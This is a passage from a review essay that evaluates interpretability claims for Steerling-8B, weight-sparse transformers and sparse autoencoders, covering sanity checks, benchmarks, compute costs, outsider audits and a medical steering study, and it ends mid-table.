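Without concept labels, the model can't learn an annotator's mistakes, and it can reveal structure that nobody thought to label. Hewitt and colleagues did not plan for their model to have a gender sense and found it only by inspection. But people have to interpret everything afterwards. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's work for each of the three circuits, and a user can't simply turn on "finance" as in Steerling-8B. The names people assign can also be wrong. Drori found the pruned circuits easy to interpret, but that didn't make them faithful.

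Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated part of this work and tested the descriptions on new text. They disable a single weight and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short computer programs, each a guess at where the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit". To score a guess $f$, they disable the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies and compute

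$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal model's prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ is the error with the weight disabled everywhere, and $L_f$ is the error with the weight active only where $f$ applies. They repeat the test with the weight active only where $f$ does not apply. In a good description, the weight recovers at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

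For one weight in the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, the winning description was that the current token is "import" or "from". Disabling the weight raised the prediction error by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two tokens removed the whole increase, and restoring it only at other tokens removed none. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
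|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is convincing, because it grows as the test becomes stricter and persists whichever of four language models writes the descriptions. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but they are counting the parameters that are zero, which make up 98% or 99% of the total. Part of the difference between sparse and dense models may arise because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, which leaves little to describe.

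As they point out, this kind of description gives the conditions under which a weight matters, but not what it then does. Most descriptions concern a single token, and none covers a condition such as being inside an open string, which the string circuit tracks. The method can't easily express such conditions, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that it missed.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tests how much claims about circuits depend on the extraction method. It trains models with about 416 million parameters to write steps of formal mathematical proofs, and compares dense models with sparse ones in which 25% to 90% of the weights are zero. These sparse models are much less sparse than OpenAI's.

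Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need a special representation. They trace circuits directly through the neurons of ordinary language models and report that these circuits are as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. If this holds widely, small circuits alone don't justify sparse training. However, the comparison was with sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show that ordinary neurons are as easy to understand as those of a weight-sparse model.

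## Which tests can show that an explanation is wrong

The evidence for the models described so far ranges from exact formulas to ratings by paid workers. A good result supports an explanation only if an unfaithful explanation would probably have done worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an explanation is faithful. If 90% of faithful explanations pass a test and 80% of unfaithful ones do too, a pass raises that chance to only 53%. If only 10% of unfaithful ones pass, a pass raises it to 90%.

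### How the models compare

The table sorts the evidence by the four questions. "True by construction" means the design guarantees the answer. "In part" means a test covered only some kinds of concept or only a few tasks, or couldn't separate labelled from unlabelled concepts. "Not tested" means the developers don't appear to have published a test.

| Model | Named part used? | Predicted effect? | Label correct? | Share of output? |
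|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators, Ismail and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Image generators, Kulkarni and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Protein model | Tested | Tested in part | Tested in part | Not tested |
| Text generator, Sun and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Steerling-8B | Tested in part | Tested | Tested in part | Tested in part |
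| Backpack | True by construction | Tested in part | Tested in part | True by construction |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tested | Tested in part | Tested in part | Tested in part |

A tested claim may still have done badly, like the bird generator whose labels were mostly right and whose switches mostly failed.

Gao and colleagues' description of their bracket circuit predicted a mistake that the complete model then made. This is the strongest single result, but it covers only one small task. Sun and colleagues also have good evidence, because they trained the same generator with and without the adversary, which showed what the adversary added. The protein model's computed properties allow exact scoring. The evidence for the face generators is weaker, because a switch with no concept training was already counted as successful 11% of the time. The claims for Steerling-8B are the broadest,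 but much of the evidence for them does not separate labelled from unlabelled concepts.

The last column has the fewest entries. Apparently no developer of the five models with concept labels has reported how much of the output the labelled concepts account for on their own. The Backpack's senses account for all of its output, but an ordinary transformer computes the weight of each sense.

The last step is linear in the protein model, Sun and colleagues' generator, Steerling-8B and the Backpack, so the direct effect of a change on each logit also follows from the model's design, regardless of what the components are named.

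### Three good results from a wrong explanation

Developers often cite low concept loss, high ratings and successful steering. A model can have all three and still come with a wrong explanation. Suppose a language model has a "finance" unit $c$ and an unlabelled unit $u$. Both are 1 in texts about finance and 0 elsewhere, and the logit of "shares" is

$$\ell = 0.5\,c + 5\,u$$

In a paragraph about banks the logit is 5.5, and the explanation is that the model wrote "shares" because of its finance unit.

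The concept loss is zero, because the finance unit is right about every text. People who see the paragraph next to the word "finance" will rate the explanation highly. Steering works too. In a football report where "goal" has a logit of 5 and "shares" has 0, setting $c$ to 20 raises "shares" to 10 and makes it about 150 times as likely as "goal". But switching the finance unit off in the paragraph about banks only lowers the logit of "shares" from 5.5 to 5.0, because the rest comes from the unlabelled unit.

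Concept loss measures what a unit detects, and the ratings measure plausibility. Steering shows the effect of pushing a unit far beyond its normal value. To find the fault these tests miss, a researcher has to change the unit within its normal range, in unsteered text.

### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced a simple control for maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They replace the network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the whole network, and compute the map again. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. For instance, the gradient explanation of a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes with the weights.

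A second control keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels of the training images. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the two controls showed that the maps produced by guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the outline of the object, as an edge detector's output does.

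Passing the randomised-weights test is weak evidence that an explanation is right, though. In the linear example, an explanation that reports the weights in the wrong order, $(w_2, w_1)$, also changes whenever they do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier that produces its own maps. The maps changed a lot, and the paper concludes that they show what the model really sees, but the test only shows that they depend on the weights.

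Failing a test doesn't always prove that an explanation is wrong either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test, so according to the paper, these tests give no reason to prefer ordinary backpropagation over guided backpropagation.

Both controls can also be applied to concept layers. Ismail and colleagues trained one image generator on random concept labels and found that its concept accuracy stayed at chance, so concept accuracy passes the test. The exact split of Steerling-8B's logits would fail, because it stays exact for arbitrary concept directions. The model's concept contribution might also stay high with shuffled annotations, since the unlabelled concepts could make up for the labelled ones. Training a small model on shuffled annotations would settle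 whether this happens.

### Random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite each hidden state $x$ of a finished model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes how active each feature is, then adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ sets most of the activities $z$ to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and few active features. Researchers, or more often a language model, then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

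In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a dictionary scores when it has learned little or nothing. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept its directions frozen at random values. The second kept its encoder weights frozen at random values, so what each feature responded to was random. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

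The soft-frozen version came close to full training. It explained 79% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 85% for full training, and scored 0.88 compared with 0.90 in an automated test of feature descriptions. It also matched or beat full training at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there.

The directions in this version are only partly random, because training can move each one until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8. That leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional hidden state typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The dictionaries with fully frozen directions did clearly worse than full training. They explained 58% of the variation and scored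 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. They matched full training only at finding a concept with a single feature, with a score of 0.70 in one setting.

Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues as showing that random dictionaries match trained ones on probing and editing. For editing, this holds only for the version whose directions could change during training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Most of their main comparisons use one training run per setting, although they repeated one setting three times. The control is still valuable because it gives a baseline above zero. A developer could run it on a concept layer by freezing the concept directions at random values and training everything else as usual.

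### Predictions made in advance

An explanation that says how much each part matters implies what will happen if someone changes that part. Madsen and colleagues write this requirement as

$$\big|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y\big| \le \xi$$

where $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change in the logit that the explanation predicts, $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that researchers then measure, and $\xi$ is the tolerated error. If an explanation gives the prompt word "bank" a score of 2.0 and masking the word lowers the logit by 0.5, the error is 1.5.

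The error is always zero at a linear concept layer, so the test is informative only when more of the network lies between the change and the result, as when someone masks a prompt word or injects a concept direction several layers earlier. None of the four metrics that Madsen and colleagues define measures this error. The bracket circuit still provides the best example of a successful prediction that could have failed.

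Researchers have to fix the tolerance $\xi$ beforehand, because any explanation passes if $\xi$ is large enough. An explanation also has to beat the trivial prediction of "no change", which will be accurate most of the time if most words in a prompt hardly affect the output. Even then, a leaky unit can pass, because its predicted effects can be accurate even if its name is wrong.

### Removing channels and probing units

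A direct way to test whether the named part of a model produces its output is to remove everything else. Guide Labs removed the residual from Steerling-8B, and the benchmark scores barely fell. A fall to chance would have refuted the claim that the model predicts through its concepts. A harder test would also remove the unlabelled concepts, leaving only the labelled ones.

If the labelled and unlabelled parts duplicate each other, removing either one may barely affect performance, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing each part separately and then both together helps avoid this mistake. Removal can also give later layers values that never occurred in training. Swapping in the unlabelled values from another image or text avoids part of this problem.

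A probe tests whether a unit carries more information than its label describes. Researchers train a new classifier to guess something unrelated to the label, such as the writer's gender, from the value of the "sports" unit. They compare it with a classifier that sees only the true sports label. If the first gets 70% right and the second 55%, the unit carries more information about gender than the label does. The probe has to be new because, as Elazar and Goldberg found, the adversary used in training can miss information that remains.

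A successful probe refutes the claim that the unit encodes only its label, but a failed probe does little to confirm it, because a stronger classifier might succeed. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes recovered linguistic information quite accurately from randomised representations, so probes also need a random control.

### Planted mechanisms

An explanation is hard to grade when nobody knows the right answer, but researchers can build a case in which they do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses images that contain several objects and trains one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map for the first model should highlight the digit, and the maps from both ordinary and guided backpropagation did. Ismail and colleagues did something similar when they planted a fault in their image generator by swapping painters.

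Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions as the features and added up about 20 of them to make each artificial hidden state, a list of 100 numbers. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, one design, TopK, found 99.9% of the true directions. The other three explained about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the true directions, and one of them found 3 of the 3,200.

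When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the share of features TopK found fell to 43%. The other three designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features, although every design now explained 71% of the variation. This is strong evidence that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a design has found the right features.

The drop for TopK also shows the limit of planted cases, since a method can do almost perfectly on one and fail on another that is slightly more realistic. No one knows how closely either resembles a trained language model. In this data, for example, features occur independently, whereas words such as "bank" and "loan" tend to appear together in text.

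### Predicting new outputs from an explanation

If an explanation tells people how a model works, they should be able to predict what the model will do. In a fair test, one group sees some outputs with their explanations and another group sees only the outputs. Both groups then predict the model's output for new prompts, or after a change to a concept. A third group should get explanations that belong to other outputs, to check that extra text doesn't help by itself. None of the models in the table seems to come with such a study. The human raters for Steerling-8B judged word lists from the training data, and those for Sun and colleagues' classifier judged which explanation looked better.

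Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar automated description test, with a language model in place of people and a single feature in place of the output. GPT-4o-mini writes a description from up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature. It then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature, when half of them do. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so a feature can get a decent score even if the model doesn't use it.

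People's predictions can also improve for the wrong reason, as with the meaningless but useful highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

### Built-in against post-hoc methods

Many of these problems affect both kinds of method. Developers of built-in explanations also argue that a finished model doesn't determine a unique explanation, a problem that applies especially to post-hoc methods. For example, suppose a model has the hidden states (2, 0) and (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs one feature to describe the first state and two to describe the second. A dictionary with (1, 1) and (1, -1) needs two for the first and one for the second. Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse, but they use different features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that real sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points also find different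 features.

Concept labels remove some of this freedom because they fix beforehand what a unit should respond to. But Steerling-8B learned three-quarters of its concepts without labels. Nothing fixes the meaning of those concepts in advance, which is much the same problem that sparse autoencoders have.

Sparse autoencoders need no concept labels and no special training of the language model, and they may find features that nobody thought to list. Researchers have applied them to models as large as GPT-4. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well sparse autoencoder features work compared with simpler methods.

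They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from a public list of names for sparse autoencoder features. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

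| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published feature name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
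| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was the best steering method, but a prompt doesn't explain the model's internals. The linear probe was among the best detectors and nearly the worst at steering. Good performance at one task therefore doesn't imply good performance at the other, and neither shows what the model does when it isn't being steered. Detection is also easier than it sounds, since counting words scored 0.914.

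Much of the sparse autoencoders' poor detection came from inaccurate feature names. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, and Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic names were partly responsible for the poor result. However, choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute that part. They matched the features of Gemma-2-9B's sparse autoencoders to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They counted a feature as predicting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's words. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, then kept at most the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than prompting.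 Most of the benefit remained when they stopped filtering for influence on the output, so features chosen only for what they respond to could often steer the model too.

This is a fair defence of the best features, but Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good one. The forum tags were also easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this can't explain the difference. Sparse autoencoders evidently contain some well-named features that affect the output, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

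Neither study includes a model with built-in concepts. Steerling-8B was tested with a different judge, different concepts and a task without instructions to follow, so its steering score of 1.148, which looks much better than any in the table, isn't directly comparable. Koh and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. Their bottleneck model read concepts from x-rays more accurately than probes on an ordinary network did, but the comparison covered only ten concepts in a classifier and didn't test steering.

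AxBench also suggests that labels may matter more than whether a method is applied during or after training. ReFT-r1 is post-hoc, but it learns from labelled examples, and it did far better than sparse autoencoders on both tasks. If a model with built-in interpretability beat sparse autoencoders, the reason might therefore be its annotations. To separate the effect of labels from the effect of timing, someone would have to train an ordinary model on Steerling-8B's data, fit a supervised post-hoc method to it with the same concept annotations, and run the same tests on both models.

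## From small demonstrations to wider use

Most of the models described so far are research prototypes built for one narrow task. Steerling-8B is the exception. Its developers offer it as a general chatbot, so users will compare it with ordinary chatbots.

### Capability and compute

Madsen and colleagues compared the base model, before instruction tuning, with six open models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They conclude that the base model scores within about 10% of the other models' average, although those models took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. The table gives average scores in per cent. The middle column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

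| Model | Base, seven tests | Base, without GSM8K | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about six points (11%) behind them and almost 16 points behind the strongest. Guide Labs advertises that it outperforms LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B with less compute. It does outperform them on the seven-test average, but both score higher than Steerling-8B when GSM8K is left out. Before mid-training, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K, close to those two models (13.1% and 17.4%). Mid-training, which included 16 billion tokens of mathematical data, raised its score to 44.4%. Its lead over them therefore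 probably comes from the choice of late training data, and isn't evidence for or against the concept layer. The peers' scores come from published reports, so differences of a point or two may only reflect how each team ran the tests.

After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B beats only LLaMA2 7B in the comparison, and the three strongest models score 18 to 22 points higher than it does. The comparison leaves out programming, where the mid-trained model solved 8.5% of one standard set of problems and 11.0% of another.

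None of these peers is a leading model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives a better idea of how far Steerling-8B is behind leading models, because Meta published both its scores and its training compute. It correctly answered about 87% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 97% of those in GSM8K, while the tuned Steerling-8B answered 45% and 49%. Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and newer models are stronger.

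According to Meta, training that model took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 500 times Steerling-8B's $7.6 \times 10^{22}$. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, some 6,600 times as much as Steerling-8B. Even GPT-3, from 2020, took about four times as much. A model trained with so little compute should be weak, so Steerling-8B's scores don't count against the method. But nobody has yet seen how a concept layer behaves in a model that can do the work people now expect from a chatbot.

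### The cost and errors of labels

Madsen and colleagues don't state what it cost to label their corpus, but a rough estimate is possible. A network needs about two operations per parameter to read a token. The annotator that labelled the whole corpus has 0.6 billion parameters and read 1.5 trillion tokens:

$$2 \times (0.6 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^{12}) = 1.8 \times 10^{21}$$

This is about 2.4% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. The annotator was trained on tags that a 24-billion-parameter model wrote for 44 million passages. If each passage took 1,000 tokens for the instructions, text and answer, the tagging added about $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations, bringing the total to around 5% of Steerling-8B's training compute. Using the larger model instead of the small annotator to label all 11 billion passages would have taken about seven times the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

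Errors look like a bigger obstacle than compute. A judge model rated how well the annotator's labels fitted each passage of held-out text, and 95.5% of passages averaged at least 2 out of 5. The developers count a 2 as a success, although it means only "weakly present". If the same rate holds for the whole corpus, about 500 million passages fall below that threshold. The labels record only which concepts are present, and nobody checked that the others are absent, so the number of missed concepts is unknown.

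Random labelling errors may average out in training, as they did in the classifiers of Schmalwasser and colleagues, but systematic errors don't. The same annotator labelled the pretraining text and the instruction-tuning conversations, so any systematic error it makes is probably in both. A hospital or bank would need to check the labels in its own field, and Madsen and colleagues accept that their human study doesn't remove the need for such audits.

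### Concepts missing from the list

Of the 33,732 labels, about 33,606 are topics, roughly 80 describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and 8 are categories relevant to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the list and medicine for 8%, because the list reflects the training corpus rather than users' questions. Few labels would help a user tell whether the model is flattering or misleading them.

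One example of this problem is a demonstration in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), Guide Labs' announcement of its chat platform. Plant and Guo asked Steerling-8B to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. They then suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender neutral. They conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

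This conclusion doesn't follow from one example. The suppressed concept isn't named after gender, so either its label is incomplete or the change in gender was a side effect. Suppression also works partly by lowering the scores of particular words, so it can remove "he" from a description without changing the model's recommendation on a woman's application. A relevant test would give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare its recommendations with and without the suppression.

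Developers could also add more labelled concepts. They stored a list of numbers for each passage when they labelled it, so they might be able to find the passages for a new concept just by comparing it with those numbers. The model would still need further training to use the concept. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, but each labelled concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling-8B. They would have to compress these lists, as they already do for the unlabelled concepts.

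### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing a text. It also changes the network below the concept layer, so a unit that responded to finance before tuning may respond to something slightly different afterwards. Madsen and colleagues kept the interpretability losses during tuning but applied them only to the assistant's final reply, so no concept loss directly controlled how the units responded to the user's words.

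Readers can't tell from the published metrics whether the units' meanings shifted. The rise in overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts is a warning sign, and the slightly better alignment score doesn't measure what activates a unit. The steering scores come from the pretrained and mid-trained models, but users of the chat platform steer the instruction-tuned model, and the developers left the steering losses out of instruction tuning.

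Running the same few thousand passages through the model before and after tuning would show which units respond to different text afterward. The shift could be larger in a leading chatbot, which usually also goes through reinforcement learning, whereas Steerling-8B's training ends with supervised fine-tuning.

### Long reasoning

Suppose a user asks how many eggs are left when a shop has 3 boxes of 12 and breaks 5. If the model answers "31", the concepts listed for that token might include "elementary arithmetic" and "food retail". If it adds 5 instead of subtracting and answers "41", the same two concepts might well top the list. The list doesn't describe the mistake, which happens in the 32 transformer layers below the concept layer.

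A model's plan is harder to explain than its arithmetic. A plan to try a proof by contradiction, formed near the start of an answer, affects what the model writes hundreds of tokens later. The concepts listed for a late token don't show that the plan was formed earlier, or why. Attribution to earlier tokens could help locate where it was formed, but a token's importance score doesn't explain the token's purpose.

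Steerling-8B works on blocks of 64 tokens and fills in the position with the most confident prediction first, so it may generate the end of a sentence before the beginning. Someone who reads the contributions from left to right may therefore mistake the order in which the tokens were generated.

Madsen and colleagues hope developers will one day monitor the concepts behind an AI agent's decisions while it works, but they haven't tested this. The tuned model solves only about 10% of the problems in a harder mathematics benchmark, so it isn't yet a good subject for studying long, correct arguments.

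### The reader's burden

Mid-training limited Steerling-8B to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token. A 500-token answer can therefore have up to $500 \times 160 = 80{,}000$ concept contributions, at most 16,000 of them labelled. Reading 16,000 labelled contributions would take about 22 hours at five seconds each.

The developers reduce this by adding up each concept's contributions over a passage, or chunk, of the answer:

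$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{t \in \text{chunk}} k_{i,t}\,\big(K_i^\top W_{y_t}\big)$$

Here $k_{i,t}$ is how active concept $i$ is at token $t$, $K_i$ is the concept's direction, and $W_{y_t}$ is the list of output weights for the token written at $t$. If chunks are about 150 tokens long, as in the web text used for training, a 500-token answer has three or four chunks, and a reader sees a short ranked list for each.

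Adding up a concept's contributions across a passage favours broad topics over decisive details. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens recommends a dose of 5 mg. A "medicine" concept that contributes 0.2 to every token gets a total of 20. A "child dosage" concept that contributes 4 to the token "5" and nothing elsewhere gets a total of 4. It may be left off the list, even though it may be the reason the model didn't write "50". Contributions can also cancel out, so a concept that adds 3 to one token and subtracts 3 from another gets a total of zero, the same as a concept that played no part.

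For a single important word, a better summary would compare it with the likeliest alternative:

$$\delta_i = k_i\, K_i^\top \big(W_{\text{5}} - W_{\text{50}}\big)$$

A concept that contributes equally to both numbers now scores zero, however large the contribution. But someone has to know which word to examine and which alternative to compare it with.

The chat platform's overview is even coarser. According to Plant and Guo, the overview shows the most common concepts in the whole chat until the user clicks on a chunk. In their example, a question about African fauna produces the concept "Wildlife", which a reader could have guessed from the question.

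### Who uses these models

Guide Labs launched the platform, Clarity, in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. The company says users can see the concepts behind each chunk, look up similar training passages, and strengthen or suppress concepts. Attribution to the prompt was planned but not yet available. Plant and Guo invite companies to become partners but name no customers and give no usage figures. When Guide Labs released the model's weights in February, it said that concept steering could replace thousands of safety training examples, and it promised evaluations and deployment case studies. The demonstrations in the June announcement are single examples chosen by the company.

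Genentech's work on the protein design model with a concept layer shows industrial interest, but there appears to be no public account of a drug programme that relied on the model's concepts. The face generators and weight-sparse transformers remain research tools.

There also appears to be no independent study of whether explanations from any of these generators help people make better decisions. Research on much simpler models suggests they might not. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its inputs and prediction. Seeing the weights of a model with two inputs helped people anticipate the model's predictions, but it didn't make them follow the model more closely when that would have helped.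 People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

Those models had at most eight inputs, so a panel of concepts from a list of thousands could easily cause the same trouble. It might instead work better, because names such as "Wildlife" are easier to take in than weights. Only a trial can show which is true, and it should include cases where the model is wrong, since explanations matter most then.

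### Whether interpretability costs capability

Madsen and colleagues argue that making a model interpretable does not reduce its capability. The concept layer takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and with the same concept list it would take up less than 1% of a leading model's. They tested the steering phases of mid-training separately and found that scores on five benchmarks hardly changed. They conclude from their scaling fits that the penalty for adding the layer stays small and fixed as models grow, but the fits can't establish this.

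The opposing view is that restricting a model to computations people can follow rules out some that work better. Weight-sparse transformers are the clearest example, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Steerling-8B's developers faced a smaller version of this tradeoff, so they kept the residual. In one trial, the concept contribution was about 0.90 with a full-sized table of unlabelled concepts and 0.80 with a compressed one, but they chose the compressed table because it was 15 times smaller.

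These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern constraints of different strength. Steerling-8B's concept layer passes the original hidden state on to the output, so it is unsurprising that the layer reduces capability only slightly. It is harder to determine how much capability a model loses when its labelled concepts must account for a fixed share of the output.

To test whether the concept layer needs proportionally more extra compute in larger models, someone would have to train pairs of models on the same data, with and without the layer, at two or more sizes. In each model with the layer, the labelled concepts alone would have to retain a set share of performance when everything else is removed. Otherwise the larger model could keep its scores up by relying less on those concepts. The researchers would then compare, at each size, how much more compute the model with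 the layer needs to match the one without it. If it needs 1.3 times as much at both sizes, the overhead is a fixed proportion. If it needs 1.3 times as much at 8 billion parameters and twice as much at the larger size, the overhead grows with model size.

Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 hours of processor time on 320 A100 chips, and an ordinary twin would take about the same amount. If the pair were trained with ten times the compute, each model would need about 1.6 million hours on the same chips. That is expensive for a small company, but the two models together would use only about one twenty-fifth of the compute that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

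## How outsiders can check an interpretability claim

Few outsiders could afford to train such a pair of models, but many useful checks need only a finished model. The checks outsiders can make depend on what the developer lets them see.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an outsider can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Behaviour, such as whether the model treats matched job applications alike | Every claim about the model's concepts |
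| Explanations through an interface | Whether explanations help people predict new outputs, and whether steering has the promised effect | Whether the explanation comes from the model that wrote the answer |
| Open weights | The labelled concepts' share of the output, extra information in a unit, the effect of removing a channel | How training gave the units their meaning |
| Weights, training data, labels and training code | Errors in the labels, and what the model learns from shuffled ones | Whatever would cost too much to retrain |

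Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software package for running Steerling-8B, gives outsiders the third level of access. Its code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. The company provides the weights for research and evaluation, and says it is reviewing how the licences of its training data affect people who use the weights. The package's first version listed the model under Apache 2.0 too, but Guide Labs later removed that line. An audit clearly counts as evaluation, but a hospital that wanted to deploy the model would have to ask Guide Labs whether it could.

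The model needs about 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it runs on a single high-end consumer card. The package can return the labelled part, the unlabelled part and the whole hidden state separately. Anyone could therefore multiply the labelled part by the output weights and calculate the labelled concepts' share of each logit.

The package contains no training code and doesn't support the search for similar training passages, so outsiders can't use it to check that search, repeat the scaling experiments, or see what would happen with shuffled concept annotations. Madsen and colleagues publish the settings of the final training run, so a well-funded group could write its own code. The basic design is easy enough to copy. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) reduces the model's essential operations to about 30 lines, but it doesn't test the model's explanations.

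Guide Labs has also released labelled text, but not the labels used to train Steerling-8B. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes the released collection, which has 10.18 billion tokens and 16,790 concepts and was produced with an improved version of the labelling system. Outsiders can use it to look for typical faults. For instance, the label "matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of the passages, so it does little to distinguish one passage from another.

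The released weights are also for the base model, so a good result may not hold for the instruction-tuned model that Guide Labs offers on its chat platform.

Other developers, including Prescient Design with its protein models and OpenAI with its sparse transformer, have released enough for outsiders to do some work. But released code isn't always sufficient, as Kulkarni and colleagues found with the earlier image generators.

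### A medical test of Steerling-8B

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering by concept can correct a model's mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard such as an overdose, and searched its replies for words that signal urgency. The model caught 51 of the hazards.

The steering experiment used the 132 hazards written by a physician. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set them to fixed values.

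| Concepts changed | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Caught hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related, set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
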